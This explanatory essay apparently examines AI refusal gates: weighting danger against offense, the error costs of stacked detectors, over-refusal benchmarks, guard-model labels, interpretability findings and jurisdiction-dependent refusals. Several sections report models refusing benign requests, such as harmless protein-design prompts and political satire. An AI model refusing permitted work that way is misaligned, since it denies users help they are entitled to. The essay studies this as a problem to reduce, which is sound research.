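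A total is also a poor guide when the gate can do more than refuse. Even a deployer who accepts the standard weights has reason to treat D and E differently, because a content warning might deal with the offense in E but would do nothing about the danger in D. *MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2025) attaches a separate action to each score. The system checks the scores in order of priority and takes the action attached to the first one over its threshold. For example, it declines to answer when the "unsafety" score is high, and puts a warning before the answer when the uncertainty score is high. Declining is worse for the provider than adding a warning, because a user who gets no answer is more likely to leave.

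The components also matter when someone has to explain a refusal. An auditor who sees only that request C scored 1.4 can tell that it exceeded the threshold, but not why. If the record shows 0.8 from danger and 0.6 from offense, the auditor can check each estimate and see that neither would have caused a refusal alone. A gate that records the components is already decomposed, even if it acts on their sum.

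### Who may set the weights

Someone has to decide that a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a missed offense. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, discuss who is entitled to make such decisions. BMMS is a set of measurements that check whether a model follows a given rulebook, such as a financial regulation or an AI company's published specification. Although it is a test of models and not a gate, its designers faced the same choice between a profile and a single score.

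They report a profile of separate measurements because combining them into one number requires weights, and no rulebook they tested supplies such weights. They write that their refusal to invent weights is "about authority, not arithmetic". A deployer has the authority to choose weights for its own product, and BMMS will compute a ranking from them, but the designers of a general-purpose tool can't choose for everybody. They do use weights within one measurement, where breaching a "must" counts 5 and breaching a "should" counts 1.5, but the rulebook's wording determines which rules get the heavier weight.

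Rhodes and Singer also found that the models came out in the same order under all 10,000 random sets of weights they drew, because the better models were better on all three measurements included. The weights do affect the order of chatbot requests A and B. A is more offensive and B is more dangerous, so B ranks higher only if danger counts for slightly more than twice as much as offense. Whoever sets the weights therefore decides which request the gate ranks as worse.

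Averaging two parties' standards doesn't remove the problem. *ShiJianBench* (2026), a test of AI investment advisers, uses one set of weights for investors and another for the platform that runs the adviser. The investors' set gives the platform's business value zero weight, while the platform's set emphasizes it. The final score averages the two sets, so it represents neither party's view of a good adviser. Similarly, a refusal threshold averaged between a comedy site and a children's app would be too strict for the site and too loose for the app.

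A better division lets whoever could waive a rule decide how much weight it gets. A deployer can then decide how much offensiveness counts for its own adult audience, but not how much danger to third parties counts.

### What separate detectors cost

The simplest way to use separate judgments is to refuse if any detector fires, but each added detector is another chance to refuse a benign request by mistake. Suppose a gate has ten detectors with independent errors, and each wrongly fires on only 1% of benign requests. A benign request gets past all ten with probability 0.99^10, or 0.904, so the gate wrongly refuses 9.6% of benign requests. With 26 detectors, one for each of SingGuard's harmful categories, the figure would be 23%.

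In practice, detectors' errors are rarely independent. The gate would wrongly refuse only 1% if all ten detectors made their mistakes on the same requests, and 10% if no two made the same mistake. Detectors that react to alarming words probably share many errors, since a question about killing a character in a video game might set off several at once. This overlap lowers the total but concentrates the wrong refusals on the people who ask such questions.

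Overlap also reduces what an extra detector can catch. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tuned seven monitors so that each flagged 1% of benign prompts. The best pair flagged 1.8% when either monitor could trigger a refusal. When Karne held pairs to a joint rate of 1%, no such pair did better than the best single monitor, largely because the monitors tended to miss the same requests. However, all seven were meant to detect harm in general. An offense detector and a danger detector have different targets, so the result is mainly a reason not to use several detectors for the same ground for refusal.

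Adding up the errors of the parts can also give too low a figure. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), seven jailbreak defenses, each tested alone, refused 60% of a set of benign prompts between them, but the assembled system refused 83%. Two of the defenses changed the text the model received, which caused refusals that no defense had produced alone. A designer has to measure wrong refusals on the finished gate, even if each part's error rate is already known.

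Stricter thresholds can bring the total back down. The Bonferroni correction keeps ten detectors at a joint false-positive rate of 1% by allowing each of them 0.1%, and it works however their errors overlap. The Šidák correction allows very slightly more but assumes the errors are independent, as *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) explains for detectors that run side by side. Under either correction, each detector misses more of what it is meant to catch. Equal shares are also wasteful when some misses do more harm than others, because a danger detector should get more of the allowance than a profanity detector.

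Joshi and colleagues' method sets the thresholds together. The provider sets a limit for each action, such as the average loss it will accept from declining to answer. Using a sample of past cases, the method finds the strictest threshold for the top-priority score that stays within its limit. It then does the same for the next score, counting only the cases that passed the earlier checks, so a request already stopped by the danger check doesn't count toward the offense limit. If future traffic resembles the sample, average losses will stay within the limits. But the limits cover only losses from intervening, so a provider that sets them too low will let more harm through.

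This method works with any kind of score, but the formula c_false / (c_false + c_miss) works only with probabilities. *To do or not to do* (2021) notes that these must also be calibrated, so that events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Guard models are often poorly calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the strongest classifiers in its comparison but gave less reliable confidence estimates. The paper's own model had the lowest average calibration error, at almost nine percentage points. That average covers the whole range of scores, so the error near zero may be smaller, but it is still worrying for a gate with a danger threshold of 1%.

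A detector's scores also need correcting when live traffic has a different mix of requests from the training data. Suppose a developer trains a danger detector on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, and it gives a request a score of 0.9. In that mix, the odds are nine to one that the request is harmful. If only one live request in a thousand is harmful, Elkan's formula for changing the mix turns those odds into 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%. That is just under the danger threshold of 0.01, so the gate should let the request through. Separate detectors help here because crude jokes may be common on a comedy site where dangerous requests are as rare as anywhere. The site can correct each detector for its own mix, but no single correction works for a score that combines the two.

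Elkan also suggests finding the best threshold by trial on labelled examples when scores rank cases correctly but aren't true probabilities. A decomposed gate then needs enough examples for every detector, and examples of rare harms are scarce. Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) ran into this difficulty in *SafetyAnalyst*. Their system lists who might be affected if a model answers a prompt, what harms and benefits might follow, and how likely, severe and immediate each one is. It then adds these up using 28 visible weights, 16 of them for categories of harmful action.

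Li and colleagues fitted those weights to 250 harmful and 250 benign prompts, or about 16 harmful prompts per category if they were evenly spread. Defamation received the highest weight, above harm to children and self-harm. Few people would choose that order, and a deployer who can see the weights can correct it, but it shows that a small sample is a poor guide to how serious different harms are. The fitting also gave almost no weight to unlikely effects. That may predict the labels in an ordinary test collection well, but it would be a serious mistake for requests involving pathogens, where a small chance of an epidemic is the reason to refuse.

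Detailed judgments also take time. SafetyAnalyst took 6.12 seconds per prompt, against 0.22 seconds for WildGuard on the same hardware, though running its harm and benefit models in parallel would halve that. It classified prompts more accurately than WildGuard on average across public tests. Most of the delay comes from writing out long lists of people and consequences. A gate with a few direct questions can avoid this, and SingGuard answers many questions in one pass. A gate could also reserve the slow analysis for suspicious requests. The first stage of *Constitutional Classifiers++* passes on 5.5% of traffic. If a gate sent that share to a six-second check, the average delay would be about a third of a second, though users whose requests were checked would still wait six seconds.

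### Three ways to combine judgments

The table compares refusing when any detector fires, refusing based on a weighted sum, and applying a fixed floor before any weights. The fixed floor here is a danger limit that no deployer can change. The last row adds a benefit to request B, such as progress on a vaccine, worth as much as avoiding ten wrong refusals.

| | Any detector fires | Weighted sum | Fixed floor, then weights |
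|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse when | Danger is over 0.01 or offense is over 0.5 | 100 × danger + 2 × offense, minus any benefit, is over 1 | Danger is over 0.01, or the sum with the deployer's weights is over 1 |
| A: danger 0.001, offense 0.2 | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| B: danger 0.1, offense 0 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| C: danger 0.008, offense 0.3 | Answer | Refuse | Refuse with the standard weights; answer on a site that gives offense no weight |
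| B with a benefit worth 10 | Refuse | Answer | Refuse |

Refusing when any detector fires is the easiest rule to explain, because each refusal has at least one detector that was enough to cause it. A deployer can also switch off one detector without changing the others. However, false alarms accumulate across detectors, and the rule misses cases like request C, where reasons too weak to trigger a detector individually add up to a case for refusal.

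The weighted sum gives the lowest expected loss if the probabilities and weights are right, but it is also the easiest rule to abuse once benefits count. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) describes a weighted score as "transparent but compensatory", meaning a good result on one dimension can make up for a bad one on another. Multiplying the dimensions penalizes a very bad result more heavily but still sets no absolute limit. If a gate adds up only dangers and offenses, a lack of offense can't cancel a danger. Counting benefits makes canceling possible, which gives a user who wants a pathogen protocol a reason to claim she is working on a vaccine. SafetyAnalyst's fitted weights counted a benefit at less than 8% of a comparable harm, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Li and colleagues warn that adding up harms and benefits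 isn't enough for safe decisions, partly because some values may have no common scale.

For this reason, designers of scoring systems in other fields often assess harm separately from the total score. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests the advice that models give to people in difficult circumstances, reports harm separately so that fluent writing can't make up for unsafe advice. Sigalapalli et al. (2026), in *ChildAI-Gov*, score the policies of educational software on five weighted dimensions, with safety and privacy at 25% each, but a product fails whatever its score if their system detects a design that manipulates children. These examples show that the arrangement is common and easy to build, but not that it produces better refusals.

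The case for a floor on danger in a refusal gate is that it keeps deployers from setting weights that trade away the safety of people who never agreed to the risk, and that it holds even if the gate badly overestimates a benefit. When the danger is below the floor, deployers can adjust the weight on offense, and the sum still catches requests like C if they keep the standard weights.

The floor also refuses real vaccine researchers, for whom an answer would do more good than harm. It therefore needs a carefully chosen danger threshold and few separate checks. If three independent checks each wrongly refused 1% of benign requests, together they would refuse about 3%, and deployers could not prevent this.

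## What finer labels do to over-refusal

The threshold examples used invented scores. Finding out whether finer labels make real systems refuse less requires counting wrongful refusals. To do this, researchers usually collect harmless prompts that look dangerous and check how many a model refuses.

### How much current models over-refuse

XSTest, the first such collection, has 250 handwritten safe prompts, which are now too easy to be useful for comparing models. When Jordan ran it in August 2026, none of the six models wrote refusals to more than 2.8% of the prompts. Newer collections are harder. The table gives refusal rates on three collections of harmless prompts and two of harmful ones. The figures for Claude Opus 5 include prompts that Anthropic's classifier stopped, while the other rows count only refusals that the model wrote.

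| Model | XSTest (harmless) | OR-Bench-Hard (harmless) | FalseReject (harmless) | StrongREJECT (harmful) | HarmBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.6% | 23.6% | 28.7% | 97.1% | 94.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 82.1% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% | 97.4% | 94.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 97.4% | 91.6% |
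| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% | 94.9% | 82.2% |

Haiku 4.5 refused more harmful prompts than any other model, and on the two harder collections it also refused more harmless ones. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found the same tendency, with a rank correlation of 0.84 between refusing harmful prompts and refusing benign ones. But models that refuse similar shares of harmful prompts can differ widely in how many harmless ones they refuse. GPT-5 mini refused more than twice as many FalseReject prompts as Gemini 3 Flash but only 2.5 percentage points more of StrongREJECT, though the gap on HarmBench was a more substantial 12 points.

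The ranking also depends on what counts as a refusal. Opus 5 itself refused only 6.2% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts, the lowest rate of the six models, but the classifier stopped another 17.4%, and counting those puts it fourth. Some researchers detect refusals by searching for stock phrases at the start of a reply. Across all of Jordan's prompts, that method would have given GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, while two judge models both judged only 20.9% of its replies to be refusals. The phrase search gives a higher rate because GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers.

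A more basic problem is that these collections come with labels but no policy. A prompt counts as "harmless" because its compilers, or a model they used, labeled it that way. *DDOR* (2026) checked the filter behind OR-Bench on 300 prompts and found that it passed 28% of the harmful ones as safe. If OR-Bench-Hard contains many such prompts, some of the refusals in the table are correct. The check was not independent, because *DDOR* presents a competing filter, which let through 0.5%, but the gap is large.

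Another collection, PHTest, includes 1,149 prompts labeled controversial. Jordan's six models refused these roughly three to four times as often as PHTest's harmless prompts. Whether those refusals are mistakes depends on the product, and a deployer can't determine that from any benchmark.

Overall rates also hide large differences between topics. In *SSP-Bench*, models refused 16.3% of benign prompts about hate and discrimination and 13.3% of those about sensitive history and politics, but only 3.3% of those about illegal activities and 2.5% of those about "unethical behavior". The low rate for unethical behavior doesn't fit the explanation that models over-refuse mostly where the issue is offense or custom.

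Changing one thing at a time is a better way to find out what triggers a refusal. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three prompts about designing proteins. The prompts in each set describe the same task with different targets. In one set, the first prompt asks for a molecule that binds to an ordinary human protein, the second to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, and the third to a bacterial toxin that the US government regulates. Differences in refusal within a set should therefore reflect the target, not the kind of task.

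In May 2026 they gave these prompts to 19 models. The refusal rate for the benign targets ran from 0% to 91.5%. Three models show why that rate needs a second one beside it:

| Model | Refused, benign target | Refused, most dangerous targets | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 3.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 23.4 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 points |

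Grok had the largest difference of all 19 models but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Kimi refused almost everything, so its refusals revealed little about which prompts were dangerous. Opus 4.6 already refused every prompt about the most dangerous targets, but only a third of the benign ones. Its successor, Opus 4.7, refused more than twice as many benign prompts without refusing any more of the most dangerous ones.

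The difference is an imperfect measure of good judgment, since even the toxin prompts described legitimate research and a sensible policy might allow some of them. Weidener and colleagues therefore added 15 prompts that any careful model should refuse. Grok and all four Claude models refused every time. Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 refused once in 75 attempts, so their near-zero over-refusal doesn't show good judgment.

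### A third label

Guard models face the same disputes over borderline prompts. The Qwen team tried to address them in Qwen3Guard with a "controversial" label for items on which two differently trained models disagree. The team trained each pair of models on one half of the data and had that pair label the other half, so that no model labelled its own training data. It then used a larger model to correct labelling errors.

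*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* is inconsistent about which mix of training examples makes a model stricter. It first reports that doubling the safe examples made a model more permissive, then calls the model trained on extra safe examples "Strict". One of these statements must be a mistake, but it probably doesn't affect the label, which depends only on whether the two models disagree.

An operator can count controversial items as unsafe or as safe. The team scored both settings with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that really are unsafe, according to the test's labels) and recall (the share of unsafe items that the model flags). These are the scores of the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, on three public tests of prompts:

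| Test | Controversial counts as unsafe | Controversial counts as safe |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Average of the three | 76.4 | 80.0 |

Counting controversial items as safe means flagging fewer items, so recall cannot rise. The gains on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation must therefore come from higher precision, with fewer false alarms. On Aegis, the same change left so many items labelled unsafe unflagged that the score fell by 15 points.

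The scores also limit what share of the controversial items each test's compilers could have labelled "unsafe". F1 is twice the number of correct flags, divided by the number of flagged items plus the number of unsafe items, so removing a group of flags raises F1 only if the share of correct flags in that group is less than half the F1 score. The compilers therefore labelled fewer than 35% of the controversial items "unsafe" on ToxicChat and more than 45% on Aegis. Because their standards differed, a cutoff that suits Aegis is too strict for the other two tests. Choosing the better setting for each test gives an average of 85.2, higher than either fixed setting achieves.

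The Qwen team calculated its headline result the same way. The 8B model's average of 90.0 over seven prompt tests uses the better setting for each test, chosen using the correct answers. With one setting for all seven tests, the average is 86.2 or 86.3, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, a competing guard model that has no such setting. The third label helps an operator who knows which setting fits its policy, and finding that out requires a labelled sample of its own traffic.

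The team also trained a smaller, 4-billion-parameter model with and without the third label. Without it, the model scored 71.1 on ToxicChat, 70.2 on OpenAI Moderation and 86.1 on Aegis. With it, the model scored 80.9, 80.2 and 90.9 at the better setting. On the other four prompt tests, the difference was less than one point. This compares two labels with three fairly directly, but it favors the three-label model, which could switch cutoffs between tests while the two-label model kept the same one.

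The setting mattered much less for answers than for prompts. On six of seven tests of responses, the 8B model's two scores were within two points of each other. The Qwen team suspects that some dataset compilers let a borderline prompt pass because they trust the model to answer it safely, while others want to block it before the model answers. If so, part of the disagreement about prompts is about what the rest of the system will do, and deciding after the model has answered avoids that part.

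The same setting can also have different effects in different languages. On RTP-LX, a multilingual test of harmful prompts, counting controversial items as safe lowered the 8B model's score from 92.1 to 74.8 in English, but from 88.4 to 43.5 in Arabic. A company that relaxed its gate after checking only the English results would let through far more in Arabic than it expected.

The "controversial" label doesn't include a reason for refusal, so a comedy site that treated controversial items as safe in order to allow crude jokes might also let through a question about growing a microbe.

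### More levels or more information

Ding and colleagues built a test of whether a scale with more than three labels works better, using items in five tiers of severity from benign to extreme. A strict policy counts only the benign tier as safe, a moderate policy also allows the second tier, and a loose policy also allows the third. Each guard model could use a different cutoff for each policy. Even so, Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts fell from 83.0 under the strict policy to 67.1 under the loose one.

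Some of that fall comes from how F1 is calculated. Half the items are benign and the other four tiers are equally common, so 50% of the items are unsafe under the strict policy but only 25% under the loose one. A gate that flagged everything would have F1 scores of 66.7, 54.5 and 40.0 under the strict, moderate and loose policies. On responses, WildGuard got those same scores under the first two policies (66.67 and 54.55), presumably because its best cutoff flagged every response. A gate can therefore get a respectable F1 score while refusing every benign item, so anyone choosing one should also check its false-alarm rate.

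Comparing models under the same policy avoids this problem. Under the loose policy, Ding and colleagues' own model, FlexGuard, scored 78.3 on prompts, while Qwen3Guard scored 67.1. FlexGuard had an advantage because its developers trained it on the same kind of severity tiers that the test uses.

Their most useful result comes from variants of the model with different training targets. The figures are average F1 scores over the three policies:

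| What the model learned from | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Safe/unsafe labels | 64.3 | 64.6 |
| Scores from 0 to 100, generated at random from those labels | 64.6 | 58.5 |
| Scores from 0 to 100, based on written severity rules | 77.9 | 77.7 |
| The same, with further training to predict the scores | 81.8 | 80.3 |

In the second row, safe items received random low scores and unsafe items random high ones. This gave the model a finer scale but no new information about the items, and it did no better on prompts and worse on responses. Most of the improvement came when a stronger model scored each item against written rules about severity. Splitting "unsafe" into separate scores for danger and offense should likewise help only if someone judges the two separately when labelling the training data.

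Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeAtlas-VL*, also found that graded labels beat binary ones for guard models that handle images as well as text. They showed each request and response to three existing guard models and turned the verdicts into five levels, from unanimously safe to unanimously unsafe. Training on these levels improved results on 11 outside tests and helped more than any other change they tried. As with Qwen3Guard, the levels come from disagreement, so a middle level could mean a mild danger or a serious one that the guards found hard to recognize.

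Wang and colleagues also trained small add-ons to predict each of the three guard models' verdicts. On their largest model, the predictions matched the verdicts 81% to 90% of the time. Random errors would be hard to predict this well, so the three guards seem to differ partly because they apply different standards. A deployer could in principle check which standard a request was flagged under, though the standards come from three development teams and don't correspond to grounds such as offense or law.

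A model that is allowed to give several labels may still give only one. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes small classifiers that can assign several categories to one item. The larger model that labeled their training data almost never did so. In the commercially usable part of the data, only 13 of 25,997 unsafe labels named two categories. One of the small classifiers learned this pattern and never gave two categories in the test. Others gave two or three in 4.5% to 8.2% of their unsafe verdicts, but no test item had more than one correct category, so nobody could check whether the extra ones were right.

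These experiments compare coarse and fine versions of a single safety scale, so none of them directly tests the decomposed gate. A direct test would train one model on a single verdict and another on separate judgments of danger, offense and illegality for the same items, then compare over-refusal at equal rates of missed harm.

### Changing one category at a time

Companies that already run separate classifiers can adjust one without changing the others. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a large adjustment of this kind. Anthropic judged that Claude Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, so at launch a classifier sent almost all biology questions to the less capable Opus 5. These included questions from people asking about their lab results or revising for a biology exam.

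On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced an update that cut these biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Its staff rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, with comments from internal and external experts, then used the rules to produce new training data and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 could now help with everyday health questions, coursework and more clinical tasks. It still passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, so professional drug developers gained little.

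The update shows that a company can loosen one category without loosening the others. Anthropic could let its model explain a blood test without relaxing its cybersecurity checks, which a single threshold for everything might not have allowed.

Anthropic's result is weaker evidence that finer labels reduce over-refusal. Anthropic changed the rules and the training data at the same time, and either change might have produced most of the improvement. The starting point was also deliberately far too broad, which made a large reduction easier to get. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use questions, but it doesn't say how many the classifier misses. Finally, Anthropic only improved the line between dangerous and harmless biology, which is a different task from separating danger from offense or custom.

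Meta made a change closer to that separation in January 2025. It announced that it would focus automated enforcement on illegal and high-severity violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs and fraud, and wait for a user report before acting on less severe ones. By Meta's own count, enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Over the same period, bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% of content views on Facebook to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%.

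Those are small shares of what people see, but the second rose by roughly 30% to 50%. Whether the exchange was worthwhile depends on how many wrongful removals must be avoided to justify one more person seeing a gruesome video, which is the cost ratio in the threshold formula. The figures also don't isolate the effect of the new priorities, because Meta loosened some of its rules on hateful speech in the same month, and posts that the looser rules allow no longer count as violations. Meta's dividing line also combines two different reasons to act, "illegal" and "high-severity".

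A chatbot provider could copy the first half of Meta's policy more easily than the second. Readers of a Facebook post may report it, but a user who asked a chatbot for a crude joke is unlikely to complain about getting one. A provider that stopped checking for offense would therefore hear mostly about answers that users later published or that shocked someone.

### Refusing what a model represents as harmless

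The labels discussed so far come from outside the model that answers, but researchers have also looked for something like separate judgments inside models. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* whether a model that refuses a harmless request has mistaken it for a harmful one or refuses for some other reason.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states, which tend to be similar for prompts that the model treats alike. Zhao and colleagues compared hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting markers that close the user's turn. They chose these positions because removing the closing markers made models refuse far fewer harmful instructions, which suggested that the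 refusal sometimes forms at those markers.

At each position, they compared the model's mistakes with two reference groups: harmful instructions it had refused and harmless ones it had answered. At the end of the instruction, harmless requests that the model wrongly refused resembled the harmless ones it had answered. At the end of the whole prompt, the same requests resembled the harmful ones it had refused. The model seems to have correctly represented these requests as harmless and then refused them anyway.

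Zhao and colleagues raise the possibility that both positions encode harmfulness, with the model's assessment changing for the worse between them. To rule this out, they needed to change the hidden states and observe the effect. They computed a "harmfulness direction" by subtracting the harmless group's average hidden state from the harmful group's, and obtained a "refusal direction" from the second position. Adding either direction to the hidden states of a harmless request made the model refuse it, so a refusal alone could not show whether the two directions meant different things.

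Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm. They told the model to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it could not, so that a word typical of refusals meant the request was harmless. For a request such as making a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request to make a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". The refusal direction thus pushed the model toward the words of a refusal even when those words meant that a bomb was harmless. In Llama 2, one of the models they tested, the similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

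This is good evidence that some over-refusal happens after the model has assessed the request correctly. Making the model better at recognizing danger would not fix those cases. But the experiment separates the model's judgment of harm from its refusal, while a decomposed gate needs to separate judgments from each other, such as danger from offense. "Harmful" here means whatever the compilers of the test prompts labelled harmful, which could include requests for insults as well as for bomb instructions. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* offers a hint of more structure, since the harmfulness direction varied across risk categories while the refusal direction stayed much the same. Those categories are topics, however, and nobody has shown that a model represents offense and danger as different reasons to refuse.

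Over-refusal may be more than one thing. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on five tasks that included translation, sentiment analysis and solving ciphers. In a typical over-refusal, the user asks for the sentiment of the sentence "How to kill a person?" and the model declines, although classifying the sentence wouldn't help anyone commit murder.

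Maskey and colleagues found that refusals of harmful requests shared much the same direction in the hidden states whatever the input, while over-refusals varied with the task. A wrongly refused translation had hidden states close to those of other translations, and a wrongly refused sentiment analysis was close to other sentiment analyses. The average over-refusal direction overlapped only partly with the direction for harmful requests, with a similarity of 0.41 at one of the layers where harmful and benign requests separated best. It also took more independent directions to describe most of the differences among over-refusals than among refusals of harmful requests.

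This does not fit neatly with Zhao and colleagues' finding that wrongly refused requests resemble refused harmful ones at the end of the prompt. The prompts may explain the difference. Zhao and colleagues used plain instructions, whereas Maskey and colleagues placed alarming text inside recognizable tasks, so their prompts differed mainly by task. Each task also had its own stock wording, such as "Translate the following sentence", so some clustering by task is to be expected. A simple classifier could distinguish the two kinds of refusal using the model's first layer, but Maskey and colleagues caution that it may have picked up differences in vocabulary between the source collections.

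Even so, their result suggests that topic labels leave out what the user wants done with a sentence. "How to kill a person?" belongs under violence whether the user wants instructions or a translation, but a gate that estimates the danger of the answer has to distinguish between the two requests.

Training data may be one reason models refuse requests that they represent as harmless. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) divides the refusals used in safety training into two parts, a stock apology and an explanation of what is wrong with the request. It identifies the apology as a cause of false refusals. Models trained on the explanations alone refused fewer harmless requests and remained about as safe.

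## Local law and local custom

A refusal gate that enforces the law needs the location as well as the text as input, because a flyer against the king of Thailand is a crime in Bangkok but ordinary politics in Sydney.

### Whose law applies

Suppose an activist in Sydney requests that flyer through a Japanese firm's writing app, which runs on an American company's model. The user is under Australian law, the deployer under Japanese law and the provider under American law, while the request concerns Thailand. Only Thai law forbids the flyer, and Thailand can do little to enforce it against any of them unless they live, travel or do business there. If the activist is planning a trip to Bangkok, that is a reason for the gate to warn her, but she can choose to accept the risk.

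The Oversight Board notes that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all tell users in their terms of use not to break local laws, but those terms don't specify which country's laws an AI system should check when deciding whether to refuse a request.

Social media companies have dealt with this problem for two decades, usually in two steps. When a government complains about a post, the company first checks it against its own worldwide rules. If the post breaks them, the company removes it everywhere. If the post breaks only the law of the complaining country, the company may block it only there (geo-blocking), or it may refuse if the law conflicts with human rights standards. This order lets companies record the two kinds of decision separately. The Oversight Board has asked Meta to publish how many government requests allege a breach of Meta's own rules and how many allege a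 breach of national law.

A refusal gate could follow the same order. It would first check whether the request is dangerous or breaks the provider's worldwide rules, including any law that binds the provider everywhere. If the request passed, the gate would look up the user's and deployer's countries in a table of legal restrictions. For the flyer, the table would return "illegal in Thailand" instead of "unsafe", and the gate would refuse only users in Thailand.

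Geo-blocking suits a chatbot less well than a social network, partly because the activist can email her flyer to Bangkok, though people can copy a blocked post too. A bigger obstacle is that a company normally serves the same trained model in every country, so a model trained to avoid insulting the Thai king will avoid it in Sydney as well. The company therefore has to put country-specific rules in a part of the system that it can vary by location, such as a guard model's thresholds or the instructions sent with each request.

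### Ten models and ten governments

In March 2026, the Oversight Board tested whether speech laws affect what models will write for people outside the countries that passed them. It sent English prompts from Australia to ten commercial models. It chose five jurisdictions that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each jurisdiction, the prompts targeted a named leader, a high office, an institution and the government as a whole.

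For each target, the Board asked the models for a protest flyer, a satirical limerick, three yes-or-no opinions and two texts about violence. It sent each prompt five times and collected 13,524 replies. It switched off the cloud companies' content filters so the results would reflect the models themselves. A flyer or limerick that praised its target or stayed neutral counted as a refusal. The Board's automatic classifiers matched human reviewers on 97% of a held-out sample.

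On average, the models refused 34% of requests for critical flyers and poems about the restrictive jurisdictions and 14% of those about the permissive ones. The averages hide large differences, as these eight models show:

| Model | Refused, permissive jurisdictions | Refused, restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
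| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Three of the eight models showed almost no gap, so a company can evidently build a model without one. Two of those three, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast, were also the most permissive about violence. They refused 72% and 73% of the requests to justify or satirize violence against the authorities, while every other model refused more than 90%.

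When asked for opinions, the models declined to give a yes or no equally often for both groups of jurisdictions (41% of the time), which is evidence against a general reluctance to discuss repressive governments. When they did answer, they more often said that users should support the permissive governments, and more often denied that there were good reasons to protest against the restrictive ones. The model's explanation or reasoning mentioned "risk" in 57% of those denials, compared with 12% of denials about the permissive governments.

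The main result comes from only two prompt templates and ten jurisdictions, so its size is uncertain. In the Board's statistical model, the odds of refusal are 8.6 times higher for restrictive jurisdictions, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.75 to 27. The AI models tested are also old, as Anthropic and OpenAI have both released several newer ones. The one the Board calls Claude Sonnet 4 was a September 2025 version of Sonnet 4.5.

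The wording of the flyer prompt is a more serious problem. It began "There is a protest in", followed by the name of the jurisdiction. The prompt didn't mention Australia, and a model doesn't normally see the network address that a request comes from, so it was reasonable for a model to assume that the flyer would be handed out in Bangkok, for example. The Board's warning that demonstrators in Brisbane might get less help with a flyer about China is plausible, but its prompt described a protest in China. The limerick prompt mentioned no protest and is a cleaner test of whether foreign law restricts speech abroad, but the 34% and 14% figures combine results from both prompts.

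### Four explanations for one refusal

The Board says that it can't determine the cause of the gap, and that a model's stated reasons are not a reliable guide to it. Its results fit several explanations, none of them completely:

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Danger to protesters | Most models refused flyers more often than poems | Taiwan, where criticism is legal, drew more refusals than one of the restrictive countries |
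| Foreign law | Gemini 3 Pro mentioned lèse-majesté or criminal penalties in almost all its replies about the Thai and Cambodian kings | It wrote all five flyers against Turkey's president, although Turkey punishes such criticism |
| Company policy | Several models said they never target political leaders | The same models wrote flyers against Donald Trump, and Google's two models behaved differently |
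| Training data | Taiwan is a sensitive subject in Chinese state media | Three models showed almost no gap, though they probably learned from similar web text |

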